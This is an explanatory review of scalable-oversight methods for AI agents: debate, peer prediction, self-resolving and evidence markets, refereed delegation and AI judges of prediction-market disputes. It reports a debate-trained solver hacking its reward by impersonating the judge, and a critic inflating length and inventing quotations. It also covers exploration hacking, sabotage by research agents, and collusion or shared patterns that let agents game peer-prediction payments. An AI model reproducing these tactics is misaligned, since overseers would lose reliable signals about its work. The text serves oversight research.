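These experiments used models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model started slightly below the judge's accuracy of about 66% and soon passed it, so the experiment shows what happens as debaters overtake their judge. In the baseline, the model only solved problems, and its reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version, it also played a critic,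 whose reward was the share of votes that rejected the answer.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments impersonating the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth closely for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which may matter more than the extra two points because an operator who can't check the answers doesn't know when to stop training.

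When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, its verdicts diverged from the truth sooner, with or without a critic. Letting the solver answer the critic then restored accuracy almost to the normal judge's level with a critic, although this rebuttal had made no difference to the normal judge. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Elasky and colleagues summarise, measured oversight in four games. They found that debate did best for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the overseen system, but that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate thus seems to delay the point at which a judge falls too far behind, but nobody has shown that it prevents this.

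The critic can also fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they make it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them.

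### What must hold before a result supports trust

Winning debates does not by itself make a system safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer must defend four claims:

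1. Training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. At that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small in use, because the developer keeps training the system on debates about its current work.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and do not yet know how to rule it out. A halt in progress also doesn't prove that training has reached equilibrium. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, neither player clearly improved after about 40% of training, yet accuracy remained below what the same model reached when trained on true answers.

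The second claim requires human judges who reliably reward correct answers and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate as the protocol, before its theorem was corrected. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right only 57.6% of the time after a debate, although a judge who settles only one narrow point should do better.

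The fourth claim requires that a few decisions cannot cause great damage, which excludes many uses of agents. Buhl and colleagues therefore put the research agent in an offline data centre that the company resets after each run. Agents that can reach the internet, like those that attacked Hugging Face, can do serious harm with a few actions, and a low average error rate doesn't rule those actions out. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for a system's safety this way.

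### Discussion and majority voting

Many papers use "debate" for a different procedure, multi-agent discussion, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. It has no assigned sides, no judge and no reward for exposing an error, and the models usually choose the final answer by majority vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured what discussion adds compared with voting alone.

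The experiments used five copies of one small model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of discussion 73.8%, and a vote without discussion 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Most forms of discussion did worse as the number of rounds grew. When one central agent combined the others' answers after each round, the group did worse on average than a single copy, so a coordinating model may not improve the answers it receives.

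For Qwen, voting's lead comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and discussion 76%. Over the other six tests, discussion averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. It is safer to conclude that discussion added little or nothing than that it usually does harm.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents count answers. Suppose an agent's belief is an urn with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, and it answers by drawing a ball. It then hears five answers, including its own, from agents with the same belief, and adds a ball for each. On average it adds 3 right and 2 wrong, which makes 9 right out of 15, so its chance of being right is still 0.6. The theorem that an agent's belief is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value, assumes that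 the average belief of the agents it listens to, itself included, equals its own. Voting does improve on the individual. If five agents are each right with probability 0.6, independently and with two possible answers, the majority is right with probability 0.68. With 25 agents, the probability is about 0.85.

The model leaves out the main reason for discussion, which is that an agent may recognise a good argument whoever makes it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the model with a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat the first majority vote under certain conditions. Later experiments mostly agree with Choi and colleagues about plain discussion. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that plain discussion beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses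 cancelling out. On a set of hard questions in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that revised their answers alone did at least as well as copies that talked to each other.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, found a version of debate that beats voting. Plain discussion lost to voting in 11 of their 16 comparisons. They then drew ten answers and started the discussion from five that differed as much as possible. They also trained the models to state how confident they were and to use one another's confidence. This combination beat voting in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. It had the advantage of extra samples and training on questions with known answers, so the result does not show that discussion is the best use of those resources. All these models are also small by current standards, and stronger ones may be better at recognising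 a good argument.

### Choosing opponents in a large group

Adversarial debate has two sides, so a large group needs a rule for who opposes whom. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs. Giving each result one critic takes much less computation than debating every pair. Elasky and colleagues found that the first objection provides most of the benefit, which suggests that one critic may often be enough. In the financial workflow, a critic would examine Agent C's table before Agent D used it. The critic would need the filing as well as the table, because it might not be able to tell from the table alone that Agent C had read thousands as millions.

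The critic can be a copy of the agent it criticises. Carro, Elasky, Kenton and their respective colleagues all used opponents that shared a model. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, those critics exposed many wrong answers. In the training experiment, the critic often conceded early but rarely later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Opposed rewards were therefore enough to make copies of one model attack each other. Kenton and colleagues also prompted the players to mislead the judge, and training largely overrode that instruction in the solver, but they did not test a model that had learned to deceive before the debates began.

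Copies of the same model are less likely to expose a mistake they share, such as wrongly treating an entry as allowed under an accounting rule. Assigning the critic the opposite side may not help much, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. A critic from another company might not make the same mistake, though different models can share mistakes too. The critic would also have to be good at spotting errors. In preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, using outside critics that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic. An operator could plant known errors in a sample of work and choose the critic that finds the most.

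Debate is harder to apply to actions than to answers. Irving and colleagues suggest one debate for each action, since an agent must see the result of each step before choosing the next. If Agent B makes 200 downloads, it needs 200 debates, and each must finish before its download starts in order to prevent harm. A company would probably reserve debate for the few actions it could not undo, and it would still need another check to identify them.

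## Paying for honest reports when the answer is never observed

A debate judge can settle the dispute over the revenue figure by checking one line of the filing. But no document settles many of the questions that matter more to an overseer, such as whether an agent's plan was deceptive or whether a program is safe. A market on these questions lacks a resolution, the step that establishes which outcome it pays on.

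Paying interest can keep traders in a long market, as Maresca found, but the answer may still come too late for an overseer who has to decide today whether to run the program. In other cases the answer never comes. A break-in would show that the program was unsafe, but five years without one would not prove it safe. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives other examples, including the effects of government policies and whether a post is misinformation.

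The usual fallback is to ask a person to value the information, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that this person knows less than the agent supplying it. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by paying each agent according to how its report relates to other agents' reports or to evidence that agents submit.

### Two reviewers and one program

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays agents by comparing their reports with one another. Suppose two agents review a program separately, and each reports whether it found a flaw. One program in five is unsafe. A reviewer finds a flaw in 60% of unsafe programs and wrongly sees one in 10% of safe programs. Each reviewer therefore finds a flaw in 20% of programs, and both find one in 8%. A reviewer puts the chance that the other found a flaw at 40% if it found one itself, and at 15% if it didn't.

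Paying the reviewers only for agreeing would fail. A reviewer that has found a flaw would earn more on average by keeping quiet, because its chance of matching an honest partner is 0.4 if it reports the flaw and 0.6 if it doesn't.

Peer prediction instead turns each report into a forecast of the other report. If a reviewer reports a flaw, the operator records a forecast of 0.4 that its partner will report one too. If it reports no flaw, the operator records 0.15. The reviewer then earns 1 minus the Brier penalty on that forecast. If the partner is honest, the expected payments are:

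| What the reviewer found | Reports a flaw | Reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 0.760 | 0.698 |
| No flaw | 0.810 | 0.873 |

Honesty pays more in both rows, so honest reporting by both reviewers is an equilibrium. Each earns 0.85 on average.

Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If both reviewers always report no flaw, each is scored on a forecast of 0.15 that the other will report a flaw. The other never does, so each earns 0.978. A reviewer that reported a flaw instead would earn 0.84. Economists call always reporting no flaw an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports no longer depend on what anyone found. In this example it pays more than honest reporting, and neither reviewer has to read the program.

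### Comparing reports across many programs

Multi-task peer prediction removes that advantage by using many similar questions. In a simple version, a reviewer gains 1 if its report matches its partner's report on the same program, and loses 1 if it matches the partner's report on a random different program. Two honest reviewers agree on the same program 76% of the time and on different programs 68% of the time, so each earns 0.08 on average. Reviewers that always report no flaw always match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. If its partner is honest, a reviewer that has found a flaw gains 0.2 on average by reporting it and loses 0.2 on average by hiding it. The operator no longer needs to know the probabilities 0.4 and 0.15 in advance.

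According to Srinivasan and colleagues, most attempts to make uninformative reports unprofitable rely on many similar, independent tasks. An overseer has many such tasks if it runs thousands of code reviews, but not if it wants to know whether one unusual plan was deceptive.

Even with many tasks, the payment rewards any pattern that the two sets of reports share. Suppose one program in five is long, and both reviewers report a flaw in every long program and in no others. Their reports always match on the same program and match on different programs 68% of the time, so each reviewer earns 0.32, four times the honest payment, by checking only the program's length. Two reviewers that both report the opposite of what they found earn 0.08, the same as honest reviewers.

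### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to models that answer in free text. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, which the paper calls the expert although it may be far weaker, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant earns

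ln Pr(target's answer | own answer) − ln Pr(target's answer)

summed over all targets and experts. The intuition is that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, whereas someone who doesn't understand it cannot predict a good solution. An answer that ignores the question leaves the expert's prediction unchanged and earns nothing.

If all the models start from the same probabilities, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues regard this assumption as unrealistic and prove a second theorem for models that start from different probabilities. Honesty is then approximately optimal if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population. For example, suppose that on a yes/no question, one answer never changes the probability of another by more than a factor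 of 2.7, and the models' starting probabilities differ by no more than the same factor. The theorem then requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts to ensure with 95% confidence that lying gains at most 0.1.

The experiments used far fewer. In the training test, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of the model, one of them told to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. SmolLM, an expert with only 135 million parameters, scored the answers. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than having a model judge the answers directly, even one with 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on an undamaged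 model, so it restored honesty without adding knowledge.

In another test, Qiu and colleagues prompted some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, and measured how well the scores distinguished the two groups. The experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the participants had up to 27 billion. When a model directly judged participants 5 to 20 times its size, its scores were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. It also improved with more participants and more experts.

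That is the best evidence so far that a weak overseer can use peer comparison to catch stronger liars. But the liars in these tests had been prompted to deceive or trained on deceptive answers, and they answered alongside honest copies. Nothing in the tests resembles an agent that has a plan to hide and knows how the operator will score it. The questions also had known answers, which let Qiu and colleagues measure success. They prove their theorems for a participant that lies alone, and they name collusion as an unsolved problem.

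The scores rank answers against one another, so they do not show whether the best answer is good enough. The method also requires a lot of computation. Evaluating two 8B models on the whole question set took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for one model with a direct judge. The full procedure compares every participant with every other, so a group of 1,200 agents would need 1.44 million comparisons per expert for each question, and an operator would have to run only a sample of them.

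### Markets that settle on their last report

Peer prediction shows who is probably honest but doesn't combine the reports into one answer. The market that Srinivasan and colleagues designed does both. Agents arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report their own. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome in Hanson's logarithmic rule. For a yes/no question, an agent that changes the forecast from *q*′ to *q* earns

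*r* ln(*q*/*q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′))

where *r* is the last agent's forecast. An agent that raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.25 if the market ends at 0.9 and loses 0.26 if it ends at 0.3.

The last agent's forecast is a sensible stand-in for the truth because that agent has seen every earlier report and has information of its own. If an agent reports honestly and the last agent believes it, the agent should expect the final forecast to equal its own on average. But a dishonest report also influences the final forecast. In an example from the paper, one agent's information implies a probability of 0.49, but it could have received information implying 0.99. The only agent after it has almost no information of its own. If the first agent reports 0.49, its score against the final forecast is −0.693. If it falsely reports 0.99, the last agent believes it and also reports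 about 0.99, which raises the first agent's score to −0.055.

The remedy is to have enough informed agents report after each scored agent to outweigh a lie. Agents too near the end of the market receive a flat fee, and because the market ends at random, nobody knows in advance which agents these will be. For the code reviewers above, the paper's formula guarantees a reviewer's honesty if at least 23 others follow it. If the operator also wants to score about 20 reviewers, it should end the market with probability 1/43 after each report. Every reviewer then has a 42% chance of receiving the flat fee whatever it says, which weakens its incentive to read the program carefully. Srinivasan and colleagues leave accounting for agents' effort to future work.

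The proof assumes that the agents reason perfectly, are indifferent to risk and start from the same probabilities, and that they all know this. Each possible finding must lead to a different estimate, so later agents can infer from a forecast what its author found. The findings must also be independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. Ordinary prediction markets need similar assumptions. Srinivasan and colleagues add only that every agent's information must have some minimum value without coming too close to settling the question.

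Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet with AI agents. If the 23 later reviewers are copies of one model, they are likely to share the mistakes in an earlier review, so they may not correct them.

The market handles lazy agreement better than basic peer prediction does. If everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody improves on the previous report, and everyone who is scored except the first earns nothing. There is still an equilibrium in which all agents swap yes and no. Srinivasan and colleagues think agents are very unlikely to coordinate on it, though that is a safer assumption about strangers than about copies of one model. If the operator scored each agent against the agent a fixed, even number of places later, instead of against the last agent, agents could earn infinite payments by alternating between forecasts of 0 and 1.

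Srinivasan and colleagues proved their results without testing the market on people or models, and describe earlier trials of peer prediction as few and mixed. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), classifies their design as a form of peer prediction and expresses scepticism about ordinary markets that settle on their own closing price. It describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which was right 75% of the time. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices. But when they placed their bets, the traders expected the replications to determine their payouts, so the market's success is weak evidence of how people trade when they know that payouts depend only on the final price.

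### Paying for evidence

A price that depends only on other prices is a weak basis for trust, and it does not show the reasons behind it. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems by letting traders submit evidence as well as forecasts. Their main example is a market for predicting which of several language models is best at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer.

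The market uses Hanson's rule, but the constant *b*, which sets the size of the payments, falls as the quality of the collected evidence rises. If the probability of the eventual outcome was *q*′ before a trader acted and is *q* afterwards, the trader earns

*b*(after) × ln *q* − *b*(before) × ln *q*′

Because these logarithms are negative, lowering *b* raises the payment. A trader who leaves the price of a yes/no question at 0.5 but submits evidence that lowers *b* from 100 to 90 earns 10 ln 2 = 6.9 whatever the answer is. At a price of 0.9, the same reduction earns only 3.3 on average, so traders earn most for evidence when the price is near 0.5. A risk-averse trader can submit evidence without betting. The operator's maximum loss still depends only on the opening value of *b*.

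Hossain and colleagues prove that if the answer is eventually observed, a trader does best to report its true belief and submit all its evidence. If the answer will never be observed, the market closes once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence, *K*, and a lottery weighted by that evidence picks the outcome. Let *θ*ᵢ be the share of the evidence that supports option *i*. Option *i* wins with a probability proportional to exp(*θ*ᵢ/*τ*), where the operator chooses the temperature *τ*. At a low temperature, the option with the most support nearly always wins, while at a high temperature the draw is close to even.

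A trader might now withhold evidence that hurts its bet. Hossain and colleagues prove that if a trader holds *m* of the *K* pieces of evidence, withholding any of them can change its forecast of the lottery by at most *m*/(*τK*), summed over all options. Raising the temperature *τ* therefore limits the effect of withholding, but also makes the result less informative. Suppose two models compete on 100 test questions, 10 of them supplied by one trader, and model A answers 80 correctly and model B 60.

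| Temperature | Chance that A wins | Limit on how far the trader can shift that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

A small shift in probability can still be worth money. If *b* starts at 100, the temperature must be about 42 under the paper's formula to guarantee that this trader gains no more than 1 by withholding. At that temperature, even if A answered every question correctly and B none, A would win the lottery with a probability of only 0.506. The formula covers the worst case, and the actual incentive to withhold may be much smaller, but an operator who wants the full guarantee will get prices close to 0.5 on almost everything.

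Hossain and colleagues accept that the lottery can be imprecise, and reply that the operator can ignore it and count the evidence directly. That is a fair answer, but it changes the market's purpose. The forecasts and the lottery become a way to pay for a good collection of evidence, from which the overseer draws its conclusion.

### Who checks the evidence

The theorems cover traders that withhold evidence but not traders that invent it, so someone has to reject submissions that are false, irrelevant or duplicates. Peer prediction is unsuitable for this because the peers may be trading too. A peer with an open bet would approve only evidence that favours that bet. A peer planning to trade later would reject everything, since each accepted piece of evidence lowers *b* and so reduces what later traders can earn.

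Hossain and colleagues therefore give the task to a language model, which acts as the judge. It accepts or rejects each piece of evidence and states its reasons. For a limited time, traders can bid for the right to challenge the decision, and the winner puts up a deposit and writes a counter-argument. The same judge then reviews the whole history and decides again. If it reverses its decision, the challenger recovers the deposit and receives a small reward. Otherwise, the operator keeps the deposit. A trader that knows the judge has made a mistake can profit by challenging it, but only if the judge can recognise the mistake once someone explains it. Hossain and colleagues concede that the judge "remains a centralized point of failure" and expect better models to reduce the risk. They have not tested the market, and they assume that obtaining evidence takes no effort, although writing a good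 test question or reviewing code carefully takes work.

For markets with a real outcome, they suggest measuring quality by how far each submission moves the judge's own forecast, in either direction. This allows a familiar trick, in which a trader could earn more by misleading the judge and then correcting it than by submitting all the facts at once. In the example by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, one fact moved a forecast from 0.1 to 0.4 and a second moved it down to 0.2. The two facts would add 0.04 to the measure of quality if submitted together, but 0.40 if submitted one after the other.

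### Mistakes that every agent makes

Suppose every agent that reads Agent C's table mistakes figures in thousands for figures in millions. Peer prediction would pay them because they agree. The multi-task version would pay them too, because their wrong figures match on the same filing and differ between filings. The scores that Qiu and colleagues use would also be high, since each wrong figure makes the others easy to predict. These methods can expose an agent that lies while others are honest, but they can't detect an error that all the agents share, because they use only the agents' reports, which would look the same if the table really were in millions.

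A self-resolving market has the same weakness, and it penalises an agent that avoids the mistake. Suppose the forecast that the figure is right stands at 0.95, and one agent notices the units and lowers it to 0.05. If later agents return it to 0.95 and the market ends there, that agent loses 2.65 even though it was right. It would have lost nothing by leaving the forecast alone, so an agent that knows the others will misread the table does best to repeat their mistake.

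An evidence market can catch the error if one trader submits the page that states the units and the judge understands it. The trader earns its payment for the evidence even if every other trader still believes the wrong figure. But when the evidence decides the outcome, that page counts as one piece out of *K*, and many pages based on the misreading would outweigh it. An overseer would have to read the evidence to see that the one page settles the question. If no trader notices the units, nobody submits the page. In the market on language models, the suggested measure of quality also gives no credit for a test question that every model gets wrong, so traders have no reason to look for a weakness that all the models share.

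Correcting a mistake that all the agents make therefore requires information from outside the group. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an operator with enough trusted agents could place them at the end of the market. For the code reviewers, that could take 23 trusted reviews of each program, and an operator who could get that many would hardly need the market. The operator could instead have one trusted reviewer check programs at random and pay the agents by the Brier score. This would take fewer trusted reviews, but it works only for flaws that the trusted reviewer can recognise.

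## Adjudicating disputed claims

A trusted reviewer who checks programs at random will spend most of their time on sound ones. An optimistic procedure lets the agents choose what the reviewer examines. One agent makes a claim and puts up a deposit, and the claim stands unless another agent puts up a deposit to challenge it within a time limit. A judge decides the matter only if there is a challenge, and the loser forfeits its deposit. In the financial workflow, Agent C would post its revenue figure and the other agents would have, say, an hour to object. If none did, Agent D would use the figure without anyone opening the filing.

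UMA, a blockchain service, settles bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Anyone who puts up a deposit can propose how a bet should settle, and others then have between two hours and two days to object. UMA's judges see only the disputed proposals. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) puts the dispute rate at about 1.5%. But a claim may go unchallenged because nobody read it. The procedure works only if somebody checks the claims and the judges decide disputes correctly, which is easiest when the dispute is about a calculation.

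### Finding the first differing step

Suppose a client pays two companies to run the same program and they return different results. Rerunning the whole program to see which is right would defeat the purpose of hiring them. In refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed, a referee with little computing power finds the first step where the two runs differ and repeats only that step.

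Say the program has 1,048,576 steps. Both runs start from the same state, where a state is the full contents of the computer's memory. The referee asks each company for a hash of its state at the halfway point. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and in practice two hashes match only if the data match. If the hashes match, the runs diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Each round halves the stretch left to search, so after 20 rounds the referee has found a single step where the companies agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. The referee runs that step to check the two results, at least one of which must be wrong.

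In the debate about regional sales, the challenger had to know which half of the total was wrong. Here, comparing hashes locates the error, so an honest company cannot lose by guessing badly. The client gets the right result if even one company is honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be honest. If all the companies give the same wrong result, the client accepts it because no company disputes it.

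*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning. A neural network's state during training can take up many gigabytes, and hashing it after every step would be too slow, so each company saves a limited number of checkpoints. The referee compares their hashes, finds the first interval in which the runs diverge, and has both companies rerun that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints. Sending up to 100 short hashes at once is quicker than halving the interval many times. With 100 checkpoints at each level, three exchanges are enough for a million training steps, and the companies repeat only about 1% of the training. The referee then compares the operations within the disputed step and, if necessary, recomputes one of them, such as a matrix multiplication. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

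Two honest companies can also get different results. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that forces the same order on every chip. It increased the training time of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 67% on an A100, a data-centre chip, and by 374% on the smaller T4. Because two companies do the work, the client pays for roughly 3.3 to 9.5 times the computation of one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof that the computation was correct would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the run. The 2025 version of RepOps works only if each company uses a single graphics processor, which rules out the largest models.

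A successful check proves that a company ran the computation the client specified. Checking would expose a company that substituted a cheaper model or stopped training early, but it would not catch Agent C's mistake. Two honest companies that ran Agent C's model on the same filing, with the same random numbers, would both read thousands as millions, so there would be nothing to dispute. The method also needs identical inputs. If Agent B downloaded a web page that has since changed, a second company can rerun the work only from Agent B's copy, and it cannot tell whether that copy is genuine.

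### Paying someone to check

Arun and colleagues assume that one honest company takes part, and leave open how to pay it. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, think it unrealistic to expect anyone in a large public system to keep checking results without pay. Suppose a check costs £1 in computing and one result in 10,000 is wrong. A checker that is paid only for finding errors needs a reward of more than £10,000 per error to make a profit.

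Effective checking also weakens the incentive to check, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. If checkers catch every false result, cheating becomes unprofitable and errors become rarer, so the checkers have less reason to continue. Once they stop, cheating becomes profitable again. Paying a fee for every check doesn't solve this, because a checker can collect the fee and report no errors without looking.

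Teutsch and Reitwießner's TrueBit system plants errors so that checkers have a reason to look even when real errors are rare. It occasionally gives the agent doing a task a secret order to submit a wrong answer, pays that agent for obeying, and gives a large reward to whoever exposes the error. If one result in 1,000 contains a planted error, a reward of about £910 covers the cost of a £1 check, and the reward never has to exceed £1,000, however rare real errors become. The operator still pays about £1 per task on average, so planted errors don't make checking cheaper.

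The scheme depends on secrecy, because an agent ordered to submit a wrong answer could tip off an accomplice and share the reward. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of planted errors TrueBit's "Achilles' heel". *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes removing planted errors. Several chosen agents must each submit an answer, and they share the fee equally if they agree. If they disagree, the step-by-step comparison begins. This prevents agents from staying silent, but the operator pays for the same work several times.

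A company that runs its own agents can plant errors more easily than a public network can. It could alter a figure in Agent C's table before a checker sees it, without telling Agent C. The planted errors would have to resemble real mistakes, because a checker that learned to spot artificial ones could collect the rewards and miss the real ones.

### Voting on questions of judgement

Many disputes have no step that a referee can recompute. UMA settles these by a vote of the people who hold its digital tokens, weighted by how many tokens each person holds. Voting takes 48 to 96 hours, and voters in the minority are penalised. Kleros, another blockchain service, draws a jury at random. People who deposit more of its tokens are more likely to be selected, and jurors who vote against the majority lose part of their deposit.

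These penalties create the same problem as paying code reviewers only for agreeing. A voter who thinks the answer is yes but expects the majority to vote no is better off voting no. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, explains that such votes often work because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to coordinate on. But voters may be afraid to vote for it if a large token holder has visibly backed another answer. At the time of the survey, UMA's five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes, and the largest 13 controlled over 65%, enough to decide a vote.

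Some voters also bet on the outcomes they decide. A Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one dispute in five over the past year, at least one voter had money on the result. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said the foundation had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost money. One voter, who admitted betting on disputes he helped settle, argued that voters without a bet spend five minutes at most on research. His argument is self-serving, but it accurately describes the verifier's dilemma, in which a voter who expects to end up in the majority anyway gains nothing from careful reading.

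The best-known dispute was over whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that traders bet over $200 million on it. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces did not match or that he wore no tie. People proposed both answers, others challenged both, and UMA's voters chose "no". Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that several news outlets had described the outfit as a suit.

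In 2026, Polymarket traders disagreed about how to interpret a bet's rule, although the facts were clear. Polymarket had asked whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but did not announce the sale until 1 June. Traders who had bet on yes said the bet should be settled by the date of the sale. Polymarket added a note saying that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, someone challenged each of two proposals to settle the bet as no, and the second challenge sent it to a vote. Contracts for yes then fell below one cent, even though the company's filing showed that it had sold before the deadline. Like the predictor in Hubinger's proposal, the traders were forecasting what the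 judge would decide.

An overseer using such a market to supervise agents would face the same difficulty. A question such as "Did the agent exceed its instructions?" is at least as open to dispute as the meaning of "suit". Precise rules can fail too. Protos describes a bet on government spending cuts whose rules relied on the total shown on a particular website. That total was high enough for a yes but rested on false claims, so voters had to decide whether to follow the rules or the facts.

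Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a UMA vote, but those that do can involve a lot of money. In June 2026, a $345 million bet on an Iran peace deal was stuck over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). By the time of the Journal's investigation in May, traders had already disputed more than 1,150 bets that year, more than in all of 2025.

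### AI models as judges

AI models could decide disputes faster than token holders. Wen and colleagues tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket bets that had since settled. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA most often, in 89.6% of cases, and GPT-4o agreed in 78.4%. These figures measure agreement with UMA, so a model that correctly rejected a bad ruling would score lower. Some of the bets may never have reached a vote, since in the Strategy case it took two challenges to trigger one. The researchers also relied on a prompt to stop the models from using information published after the decision.

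The models were much worse at predicting which bets would lead to disputes. The best model was right 57% of the time when given only the rules and dates of a set of bets, half of which were later disputed. An operator therefore can't expect such a model to identify in advance which questions will be disputed. Wen and colleagues think disputes arise mainly from later events and conflicting reports, though the Zelensky case shows that an ambiguous word can be enough to cause one.

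Kota tested whether several models judge better than one. He used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market whose own staff settle its bets, and treated Kalshi's rulings as correct. The three judges were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. All three read the same web sources, up to ten, before answering yes or no and stating their confidence. The best single model was right 82.42% of the time. Weighting the three models' votes by confidence raised accuracy to 83.43%, or 12 more correct answers. Kota calls this gain significant but reports no significance test.

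A simple majority of the three models was right 82.93% of the time, compared with about 91% if their mistakes had been independent. Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases that DeepSeek got wrong. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means failing on exactly the same questions. One cause was the shared evidence. When none of the ten sources mentioned that the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, all three models concluded that he hadn't.

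In a second arrangement, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers before voting. Accuracy was 76.11%, about seven percentage points lower than in the first arrangement. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, and a net loss of two correct answers is too small to explain the fall. This undercuts Kota's conclusion that confidently wrong models had talked the others out of correct answers. Accuracy was already low before the models saw one another's answers. When all three agreed at that stage, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the first arrangement. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deliberation does harm, though it gives no sign that it helped.

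Kota's proposal for deciding which questions to pass to people is more useful. The table shows how often the majority vote was right, depending on whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| Vote | Confidence | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.9% |
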